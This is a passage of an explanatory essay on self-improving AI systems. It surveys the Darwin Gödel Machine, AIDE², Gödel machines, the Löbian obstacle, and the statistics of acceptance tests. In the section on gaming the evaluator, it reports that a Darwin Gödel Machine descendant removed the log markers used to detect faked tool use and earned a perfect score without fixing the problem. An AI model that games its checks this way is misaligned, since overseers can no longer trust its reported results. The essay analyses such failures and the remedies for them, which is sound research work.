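Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, worked on a much larger scale at Amazon. Their agents handled the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Post-training is the tuning that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. The aim was to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles.

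In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same training software, which people had checked beforehand. One agent reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a new training schedule. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round, following rules it could not edit. The policy listed the current best settings, the ideas worth trying and the dead ends.

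| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start (recipe written by people) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, largely by fitting the equation puzzles, but the competition score hardly changed. Under the next search policy, the agents looked for changes that would help in the competition even if they lowered the internal score. On 1 June 2026, the resulting entry ranked eighth among about 4,000, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

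Only the search policy and a log of findings carried over from one round to the next. Every agent started again from the original software and model, not from an earlier winner. Shi and colleagues had first tried a more natural arrangement, in which specialised agents passed unfinished work to each other like a human research team. It failed, they think partly because accidental variation accumulated along with the intended changes, and the results were no longer comparable.

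This is impressive automated design, but weaker evidence of self-improvement. The agents trained the Nemotron model, but it never took over their research. The part of the designer that improved was a policy document. Shi and colleagues call 0.86 a held-out score, but the agents checked the competition's leaderboard after each round and used it to decide what worked, so they were partly optimizing for that score. Shi and colleagues also ran the campaign only once. They applied the system to models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without a human result to compare, those runs show only that the loop can finish at that size.

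A system can also change both weights and software. *SIA-W* first revises an agent's tools, prompts and code over several generations, then trains the weights on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying criminal charges, changing both scored 16 percentage points higher than changing software alone.

### Scaffold code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Most self-modifying agents edit their scaffold rather than their weights, which takes much less compute. Because the scaffold is code, improving it is also a programming task, and language models are good at programming.

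The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change helps. The DGM runs tests instead. It starts with an archive containing a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Then it repeats the following steps 80 times:

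1. Select a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. Diagnose. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes a feature that would help.
3. Modify. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and builds the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
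5. Archive. The DGM keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step is an unusually lenient acceptance test, which works because of the first step. Say one agent solves 40% of its tasks and has four working children, while another solves 30% and has one. Dividing score by children gives 10 for the first agent and 30 for the second, so the DGM would choose the weaker one roughly three times as often. A weak agent may contain a half-finished idea that one of its descendants completes. The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench includes two versions that scored lower than their parents.

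On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with the agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves a tool for viewing selected lines of a file and another for replacing a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

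The Polyglot figures are for the full benchmark. The best agent scored about seven points higher, 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that had guided the search. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls, and the full DGM beat both. In one, the DGM had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change made all later progress harder. In the other, the original agent made every modification, so the agent making the changes never improved. Its scores rose early and then levelled off, at 39.0% on SWE-bench according to Capybara in Silicon Valley.

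The 11-point difference between 39.0% and 50.0% is the DGM's main evidence of recursive gain. It suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents. But the two runs soon had different agents to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that such a comparison tests whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. Only a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers start with the same agent, could show that the later improver is better.

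The DGM's improvements carried over to other language models and benchmarks, though by very different amounts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, while the one that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

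The DGM could not change its language model, its archive or its rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining the model because a single run on SWE-bench already takes about two weeks. They acknowledge that the model limits how much the DGM can improve by changing its scaffold.

They also assume that a better programmer is a better self-improver. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is not always true. For example, an agent might score well with code so tangled that none of its descendants can improve on it. Their system therefore rates an agent by its descendants' success as well as its own score.

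### AIDE²: rewriting an AI researcher

Repairing software is only a small part of what an automated AI designer does. AIDE² practises on tasks much closer to that work, such as training models and improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a vendor's results, since everyone who wrote it works at Weco AI, which built AIDE² and uses similar agents in production.

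AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure of success, for example the training script of a classifier and its accuracy. It keeps revising the code until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars, and then hands in one solution. The outer loop does the same thing one level up, with the research agent's own code as the thing to revise. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, rewrites the best version, and keeps the rewrite if its grade is higher. The grade of agent *a* is

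*g*(*a*) = (1 / *T*) × Σₜ *r*ₜ(*x*ₜ)

where *T* is the number of tasks, *x*ₜ is the solution that the agent hands in for task *t*, and *r*ₜ scores it on data the agent has not seen. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade by spending more.

In the main run, which lasted eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them passed and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Weco ran the experiment twice more, and only two rewrites passed in one run and four in the other.

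The final agent equalled or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any task that had guided the search. The final agent also gamed its scores less often than the starting agent did, although the loop had not selected for this.

Much of the improvement seems to come from using the budget better. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, and it reread its entire history whenever it drafted or improved a solution. The final agent spreads its attempts over five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and reads only a short summary of its history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Some of its code has no effect. For example, Weco found that its penalty for scores that look like lucky outliers had never changed which solution the agent chose.

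Weco calls the process recursive because each step edits the last accepted rewrite. But in the main run, Weco's human-built agent did all the editing, whereas recursive self-improvement requires the improved agents to make the next improvement.

Weco tested this separately, in what it calls an ignition test. The self-improved agent from step 47 controlled the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent controlled it in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent. This is close to the swap test that most studies omit. The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one.

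The self-improved agent got near its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. If that held up, it would be a sign of recursive gain. But three runs of each agent are too few to tell, given how much the runs varied, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say a decisive test would cost too much.

Capybara in Silicon Valley summarises Weco's own scale for such claims. At Level 1, self-improvement is a better investment than human engineering. At Level 2, the improved agent is also better at making improvements, and at Level 3, progress keeps accelerating on the same budget. Weco claims only Level 1.

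### The improving procedure itself

Some systems let the improver change. An early example with language models is the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Zelikman and colleagues. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, an improver produces solutions to ordinary tasks, and the quality of those solutions determines how the improver should change.

Suppose the crop-disease designer has a routine for improving classifiers. It would score the routine by running it on ten classifiers and averaging the scores of the resulting classifiers. It would then apply the routine to the routine's own code, run the new version on the same ten classifiers, and keep whichever version of the routine did better.

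Later systems separate the improver from the product less clearly. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) performs tasks and edits its own code to lower its cost, run faster and score better on benchmarks. Its developers wanted gains in programming ability to help it make later changes, "hopefully compounding". According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent alters its own code while running and aims to search every possible agent design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with Hyperagents, the self-monitoring agents from the same line of research as the DGM, because both can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

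This is level three in Thórisson and colleagues' scheme, and the kind of change that a runaway would most plausibly involve. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng stress that an editable improver isn't necessarily a better one. A designer that can rewrite its search rule can make that rule worse, and it may take many projects to notice. The early-stopping routine, for instance, might save money on ten leaf classifiers and then cut off the one blight predictor that needed longer to improve.

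### What the 2026 surveys find

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a preprint from researchers in China, posted on 10 September 2026, that ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by their capacity for self-improvement. At the lower levels, people still lead most of the development. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a scale by Duan and colleagues, probably the same one, that runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. It places its own system, which compiles skills for robots, at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

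In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider it established that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Existing studies have not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey, also from September, has not yet been peer reviewed.

Huxiu's history, from the same month, is stricter about recursive gain. It accepts that systems can make lasting changes and run the whole loop on their own within set limits, but finds too little public evidence that the improved systems are better improvers. The two verdicts are closer than they look, because SEAL and the DGM support a claim about limited settings, while Weco's comparison of old and new improvers was inconclusive.

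The way researchers test these systems is a good reason for caution. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement. In 60% of them, researchers tested the system on tasks that had played no part in selecting its changes. In only 22% did they rerun the whole loop and independently test the results of at least two reruns. It's therefore hard to say whether most of these systems would do as well on a second attempt, and Weco's three runs show how much the results can vary.

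Wu and colleagues also say that a central difficulty is how changes interact. The crop-disease designer could update its notes, retrain its language model and add the early-stopping routine in the same week. If its next classifier makes fewer errors, that result won't show which of the three changes helped, or whether one of them did harm.

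## How can it tell that a change is an improvement?

The crop-disease designer has written its early-stopping routine and must decide whether to keep it. It can reason about the routine before running it, or run it and look at the results. Thórisson and colleagues count this choice among the main design choices in self-programming. Some methods judge a program beforehand, from its definition or its record, some judge it afterwards by what it contributed, and some do both. The strictest way to judge beforehand is to require a proof. Nearly all of today's self-modifying agents judge changes afterwards, by testing them.

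### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program's goal is a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

where *r* is the reward at each moment and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The machine works like this:

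1. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher.
2. The proof searcher holds axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards, the cost of each computation and the machine's own initial code.
3. It runs many small programs that generate proofs, giving more time to those with a higher starting probability. Along with the proofs, these programs write candidate replacements for the machine's code.
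4. It looks for a proof of one particular theorem: *u*(switch to this replacement now) > *u*(keep searching).
5. When it finds one, it hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Step 4 cleverly compares the replacement with "keep searching", which includes every better replacement that the search might find later. A greedy system would compare it only with the current code. Suppose the designer finds a rewrite that cuts its computing time by 5%, but would wipe out a half-finished search that will probably cut it by 50%. The rewrite fails the test even though it is better than the current code. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost at once: if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for another.

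The proof also covers later rewrites, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including how it changes itself. But the proof is relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the agricultural service wrote a utility function that rewarded the wrong thing, a Gödel machine would pursue the wrong thing even though its proofs were valid.

### Why such proofs are rarely available

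Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. The machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of not making it, only to show which is higher.

Proving that the early-stopping routine helps is much harder. It helps only if training runs that look bad after ten minutes usually stay bad, and if the money saved is spent on something better. To prove that, the designer would need axioms about how networks learn and which leaves farmers will photograph. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms describe a set of possible environments. But axioms that assume little will rarely be enough to prove which code is better, and adding stronger assumptions risks making them false.

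Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that requires proof must ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. A machine with limited power also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. This seems wrong about engineering, where people improve classifiers every day without proving anything about them.

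Proofs are more practical when they only have to show that a change does no damage. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), the system that changes is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change along with a proof that the new interpreter only adds to what the original could do. A small trusted checker verifies the proof before the change takes effect. In one example, the checker accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers and give 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

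The checker does not assess whether that way of multiplying numbers is useful. The crop-disease designer could similarly use proofs to show that the early-stopping routine never deletes a photograph or exceeds the budget, and use tests to find out whether the routine helps.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose the designer acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, and considers handing over to a successor that uses the same system but finds proofs faster. It can't check the successor's decisions in advance. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue, in a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), that a system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle. So the designer needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

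Löb's theorem prevents a designer with a consistent proof system from proving that the system is always right. The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. A designer that could prove its system always right could prove that statement for every *P*, including "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless.

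This is the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the work in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it. The designer could still approve a successor with a weaker formal system, but that successor could only approve one weaker still, so each generation could prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine that rewrites its own source code also faces this difficulty, since it can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound.

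Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle:

- *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, and develops another solution that changes how the agent reasons about its own assertions.
- *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.
- *Working through a small tiling result* blames the attempt to make one proof of fixed length vouch for all future proofs of any length. It tentatively suggests a rule that deals with each new successor as it comes along.
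- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that don't.

The obstacle matters less for current agents, because they don't wait for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares themselves thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But a designer that relies on tests still has to trust a successor whose work it can't follow in detail. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the aim as finding properties that "tile", meaning that if both a system and its successor have them, no self-modification will remove them. Ideally, "never train on the test photographs" would be such a property for the service.

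### Kumar's two options

Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked how to ensure that a modification is safe when nobody can predict what it will be. He rejected two obvious answers in an interview, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019).

One option is to restrict a system's ability to produce other AI agents. Kumar objected that this forbids self-improvement instead of making it safe. The other is to permit only the kinds of self-improvement that people have judged safe enough, such as software updates or extra memory. He thought separating safe changes from unsafe ones would take such a deep understanding of self-improvement that anyone who had it could probably solve the whole problem. He also thought permitting only limited changes would leave out the case he cared about, in which an agent builds another so capable that people can't directly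 reason about its safety. The parent agent then has to do some of that reasoning, and people have to be able to trust it.

The last objection depends on what one wants to build. The agricultural service doesn't need a successor beyond human understanding, so a short list of permitted changes would be a good answer for it. His point about sorting changes still applies to such a list. A note telling the designer to "ignore failures on cloudy days" could do as much damage as bad code, even though updating the designer's notes sounds harmless.

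### Why no acceptance test is perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if candidates can be any program, no automatic acceptance test that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose such a test existed and the current program scored 0. Someone could then write a candidate that runs the test on its own code, then scores 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test would therefore either accept a candidate that is no improvement or reject one that is.

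The same trick defeats a search that only has to find one improvement among many proposals. It also defeats a randomized test, even one that is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

This is a worst case. A leaf classifier doesn't contain a copy of the test used to evaluate it. Moser and colleagues also acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a classical result from 1953. An acceptance test can be perfectly reliable if it rejects every change it can't confirm is an improvement, but it will then miss some improvements.

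Moser and colleagues' result about ordinary, limited tests is more worrying in practice. If the designer considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for a fixed time, it can reliably find one that improves the score on those runs. But they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one, so a designer could keep passing its acceptance test while getting worse.

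### How luck gets through a test

Even an honest test with no one trying to beat it will accept some useless changes. Suppose the designer tests 100 leaf classifiers, each on a separate random set of 400 photographs, and all of them are in fact right 80% of the time. The standard error, the typical size of the luck in each score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will seem to be right about 85% of the time. On new photographs it will fall back to about 80%. The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard errors for the best of 10 to 3.2 for the best of 1,000. If the classifiers share one set of photographs, they also share some of their luck, and the winner's lead shrinks.

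Testing changes one at a time has a similar problem. Suppose the designer tries 200 changes to itself that do nothing and 20 that help. If its acceptance test has a false-positive rate of 5%, it will keep about ten of the useless changes. If the test also catches 80% of the helpful ones, it will keep about 16 of those. Ten of its 26 accepted changes, or about 38%, will then be useless.

The designer could cut the false-positive rate to 0.025%, which is 5% divided by 200. It would then rarely keep a useless change, but with the same amount of test data it would catch only about 3 of the 20 good ones. To catch 16 again, it would need about three times as much data.

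A useless change can do harm by making the designer's code longer and harder to understand. The test also passes slightly harmful changes nearly as often as useless ones.

### Gains on failures, losses elsewhere

Self-improving agents usually start from their failures, so a change may fix those and break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive an acceptance rule for this case. It applies to agents that rewrite their scaffold while the language model stays fixed. The overall gain from a change satisfies

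gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*) × *D*

where *Z* is the agent's current failure rate, *L* is how much the change adds to overall performance by doing better on failed tasks, and *D* is the average size of the change in performance, up or down, on tasks that used to succeed.

Suppose the designer fails on 30% of its projects. A rewrite fixes enough of them to add 6 points to its overall success rate, and shifts its results on the other projects by 4 points on average. In the worst case, all those shifts are losses, which lower the overall rate by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, so the rewrite gains at least 3.2 points. The rule accepts the rewrite only if this minimum gain exceeds a margin for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the chance of adopting a change that doesn't help stays below a known bound. The proof assumes that the test tasks represent real use and that the reward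 measures what people want.

The rule can confirm improvements only up to a certain level of performance. As the designer improves, it has fewer failures left to fix, and eventually even fixing them all couldn't outweigh the losses that the rule assumes. Cai and colleagues raise this limit with a second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses. But as performance nears its maximum, the remaining gains get smaller and can take more testing to verify. As a rule of thumb in statistics, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tests.

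This matters a lot for runaway self-improvement, because a system that properly verified its changes would tend to need more resources for each successive step, unless it also found more efficient ways to test. A system that skipped verification could change itself faster, but many of the changes wouldn't be improvements.

### When a model judges its own work

Tests on photographs need people to supply the right diagnoses. Asking a language model whether a change looks good takes much less effort, but it works only if the model can both produce good solutions and recognise them. Researchers call the difference between these two abilities the generation-verification gap, and it varies by task. Almost anyone can check a completed sudoku, but checking advice about planting dates may take a whole season.

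Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, study small models that check their own reasoning and try alternatives. They prove that this guarantees improvement if the checking errors stay within certain bounds. A simplified calculation shows why the errors matter. Let a model produce a good solution with probability *p*, and let its checker accept good solutions with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*. The share of accepted solutions that are good is

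*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With *p* = 35%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 10%, this share is 81%, so the checker is very useful. If *a* equals *b*, the share stays at 35%.

Kaddour and colleagues' 2026 measurements are closer to the second case. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own repairs, its AUROC was 0.58. A yes-or-no checker with that AUROC that accepted 80% of the good repairs would also accept 64% of the bad ones. The share of good repairs would rise only from 35% of all repairs to 40% of the accepted ones.

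A model may also have a self-preference bias, rating its own work above equally good work from elsewhere. This is plausible because a model that misunderstands a setting when it writes a repair will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the repair. But the overconfidence of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers doesn't by itself show self-preference, since they might overrate other work just as much.

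To tell whether a model is lenient or biased towards its own work, researchers can have two equally successful models review both their own repairs and each other's. A model that gives its own repairs 73% and the other's 72% is lenient, while one that gives its own 73% and the other's 50% is biased. Leniency is the smaller problem, because it raises all candidates' scores alike. A biased designer would favour successors that make the same mistakes as it does, and could reject better ones because they work differently.

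### Gaming the evaluator

The designer can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, as EURISKO's credit-stealing heuristic did. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't, and the evaluator used markers in the agent's logs to detect this. One descendant agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the underlying problem.

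Lo and Zhao also prove a theorem about what happens when an agent searches hard under a faulty evaluator. Their model is about populations that adapt to a changed environment, but it fits a farm well. Suppose a farm resows its whole harvest every year. One variety yields only in dry years and the other only in wet years. If 60% of years are dry, the farm's stock of seed grows fastest in the long run when 60% of the seed is the dry-year variety. For a farm that sows a share *f* instead, the growth it loses each year, on a logarithmic scale, is

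*R*(*f*) = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / *f*) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / (1 − *f*))

An agent that advises the farm starts at *f* = 40%. In each round, it generates several variants of its advice, the evaluator picks the best, and the agent learns a little more in the same direction. But the evaluator wrongly treats 30% as ideal. The theorem has three parts:

1. The agent approaches the evaluator's target exactly as fast as it would approach the right one, and generating more variants speeds it up.
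2. Its true loss doesn't vanish. In this example, the farm's yearly growth factor starts about 8% below the best possible and ends about 17% below it, while the evaluator sees steady progress.
3. If some other farms already sow 60%, they eventually outgrow this one, so the population as a whole recovers. It recovers at a rate of 2*R*(30%).

Since *R* measures both the yearly loss and the speed of recovery, the errors that last longest in this model are the ones that cause the smallest yearly loss. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on there being other farms that ignore the evaluator. A designer has no such competitors if every version of it is judged by the same faulty test. The theorem also takes the evaluator's error as a premise, so it can't show how common such errors are.

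### Which remedies work?

Hidden tests make gaming harder, because the designer can't fit its product to photographs it never sees. But each decision to accept or reject a change reveals something about those photographs. Shi and colleagues' agents, for example, used a competition's leaderboard after every round to decide what worked. After hundreds of decisions, a hidden test set may be little better than training data. Cai and colleagues' guarantee also requires new reference data after each adoption. For the agricultural service, agronomists could have to diagnose 400 more photographs for every change the designer keeps.

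Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation and human oversight. An outside evaluator is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the designer, so another copy of the same model is a poor choice. Agronomists who visit the fields are slow but make good evaluators. The evaluator should also collect its own evidence. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluator had recorded tool use on a separate computer, the agent couldn't have raised its score by editing its logs.

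Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a change turns out badly. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents in everyday use. It tests each rewrite on failures from real use, asks the user's approval before installing it, and can roll back if the new version fails its health checks. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it helps only with failures that someone notices. In Moser and colleagues' chain of updates, no step would trigger a rollback, because every step raises the measured score. Comparing the current version with a much older one on fresh, broader tests has a better chance of revealing a decline that the score misses. Rollback also can't undo the effects of bad advice that farmers have already followed.

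The remaining option is to put the goals and the acceptance test where the system can't edit them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that other safeguards are incomplete without such limits. An agent that controls how it learns, or which edits it accepts, can keep performing well in the short term while becoming harder to correct. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a revised improver may relax its own acceptance criteria, so any guarantee about the old improver needs checking again.

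In Amin's system, a checker can change only if another checker one level up approves. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only if it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement according to its current utility function.

A fixed acceptance test can still be bad. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent didn't need to change the scoring rule to get its perfect score, and a designer that can't edit a rule can't fix its flaws either. The agricultural service should therefore keep the test on a computer that the designer can't write to, and have its agronomists revise the test whenever farmers report a failure it missed.

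## Why do these abilities resemble the requirements for general AI?

When a narrow AI system can't handle a task, engineers intervene. If coffee rust reaches the district, someone has to notice the new disease, collect photographs, choose a training method, test the result and install it on the phones. Liu and van der Schaar observe that traditional machine-learning systems never had to judge their own abilities, because people made these choices for them.

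A general AI would have to handle a new problem, such as coffee rust, without waiting for engineers to adapt it. An automated AI designer does those engineers' work, so the two need many of the same abilities. A designer could still be far from general AI, because general AI also needs abilities that a designer doesn't, and a designer may need only modest versions of the ones they share.

### Sub-goals and self-models

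Thórisson and colleagues gave a direct argument for self-models in their 2012 paper on self-programming:

1. A system that extends its own knowledge has to set itself sub-goals.
2. Its sub-goals are useful only if they take into account what it can do.
3. So it needs a model of itself that includes its abilities and limits.

Suppose the crop-disease designer has to learn how weather affects potato blight. If it can access the weather service's database, "download ten years of rainfall records" is a good sub-goal. If it can't, "ask an agronomist for the records" is a better one. To choose between them, the designer has to know what it can access itself, which it can't work out by thinking about blight or rainfall.

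Thórisson and colleagues also want a general system to know how much time and memory it has, and whether its knowledge suits the problem at hand. They think a system that improves its own mental abilities must also observe, model and understand its internal operation. They recommend building such systems from many small, simple parts, because a system can't observe the workings of a large part well enough to model them.

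The first step of the argument is too strong. A leaf classifier that retrains every night on whatever photographs farmers send extends its knowledge without setting sub-goals. The argument works better for a system that decides what to learn next. Even then, the self-model can be simple. The designer needs only a list of its tools and permissions to choose between the database and the agronomist.

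The stronger claim, about understanding one's own internal operation, fits current systems poorly. Most of a modern automated designer's ability comes from a language model, a single enormous component that is very hard to inspect. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold without a detailed account of how its language model works.

### AERA's requirements and principles

Three of the four researchers behind the 2012 argument also helped to build a system along these lines. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. It is a design for systems that control machinery, such as robots or power grids, in surroundings that engineers can't fully describe beforehand. They assume that such a system will always be short of knowledge, time and computing power. It has nine requirements:

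- R1: fulfil its mission, meaning the goals and constraints its designers set, and change its priorities when resources run short.
- R2: operate for long periods without its designers.
- R3: be independent of any particular domain or task.
- R4: model its environment and adapt to changes in it.
- R5: plan continuously and in real time, while also predicting what will happen.
- R6: control what it pays attention to.
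- R7: model itself.
- R8: handle incomplete, uncertain and inconsistent information.
- R9: form abstractions from what it has learned.

R7 is useful in practice because a system with a self-model can predict whether its actions will succeed and can move computing time to its most urgent goals when it has too much to do.

The architecture's name refers to three principles. Autocatalysis, a term from chemistry, means the system's normal operation creates and replaces its own parts. Endogeny means its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals, so people can instruct it but not steer it directly. Reflectivity means it can analyse and rewrite its own structure, apart from some protected parts such as its motivations.

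AERA stores its knowledge as many small "models", each linking a cause to an effect. Suppose it controls a greenhouse and has a model that opening the vent lowers the humidity. When the vent opens, AERA predicts that the humidity will fall. If its goal is lower humidity, it runs the same model backwards and gets the sub-goal of opening the vent. AERA is a working example of the sub-goal argument, because its sub-goals come from its knowledge of what its own commands do.

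AERA learns from surprises. If the vent opens and the humidity stays high, it looks through recent events for an explanation. It might add a model predicting that the vent model fails when it rains. New models start with a low reliability rating, so they have little influence until they make correct predictions, and AERA deletes those that keep failing. Unlike a Gödel machine, it never has to prove that a change is worthwhile.

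### What the AERA prototype learned

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype called S1 on conversation. One person interviewed another from a separate place, and they saw each other as avatars across a virtual table with objects on it. Sensors tracked their head and arm movements, and software recognised their words and analysed their intonation. S1 watched until it could predict all the main kinds of event in the conversation, then took either role in an interview with a person.

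S1 started with a small "seed" of knowledge. The seed contained basic commands such as grabbing and pointing, models of what those commands do, categories for what it sensed, and a few goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which in practice meant getting a "thank you" or a new question.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Instructions to pick up and move cubes and spheres | Questions and answers about recycling everyday objects |
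| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time S1 spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns it observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 learned to take turns, put words in the right order and point at a spot while saying "there". It also learned that "it" in "put it there" means the object someone has just mentioned. In one variation, the interview had a time limit, and S1 saw the interviewer interrupt as the limit approached. When S1 was the interviewer, the other person deliberately gave slow answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted.

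This was an impressive result for 2013, but a narrow test of a system meant to be independent of its task. The researchers looked for errors by inspecting videos of the conversations. The people in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and in the second S1 talked with someone it had already watched. In a statistical analysis, the timing of its behaviour was similar to people's, though its complex patterns were less elaborate than theirs. Nivel and colleagues think the same design could handle a vast number of tasks, because it stores knowledge in a way that isn't specific to conversation. They acknowledge that they would need to show it can scale up before claiming self-improvement in general.

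The prototype is weak evidence about self-models in particular. S1 recorded when its predictions and goals succeeded or failed, and learned the conditions under which its own models worked. But it didn't use a self-model to manage its own operation, for example by dropping less important goals when it was overloaded. Nivel and colleagues had built that function but didn't use it in this demonstration. S1 therefore learned a lot with a limited self-model. But it learned only by watching and couldn't invent experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge, which is the task where the argument about sub-goals would apply most strongly.

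### Comparing definitions of general AI

The idea that general AI should improve itself is as old as the field. *Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal's aims included making machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, "and improve themselves". The name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, became common much later, through a 2007 book that included "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" in its description.

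Three newer accounts come at the question differently:

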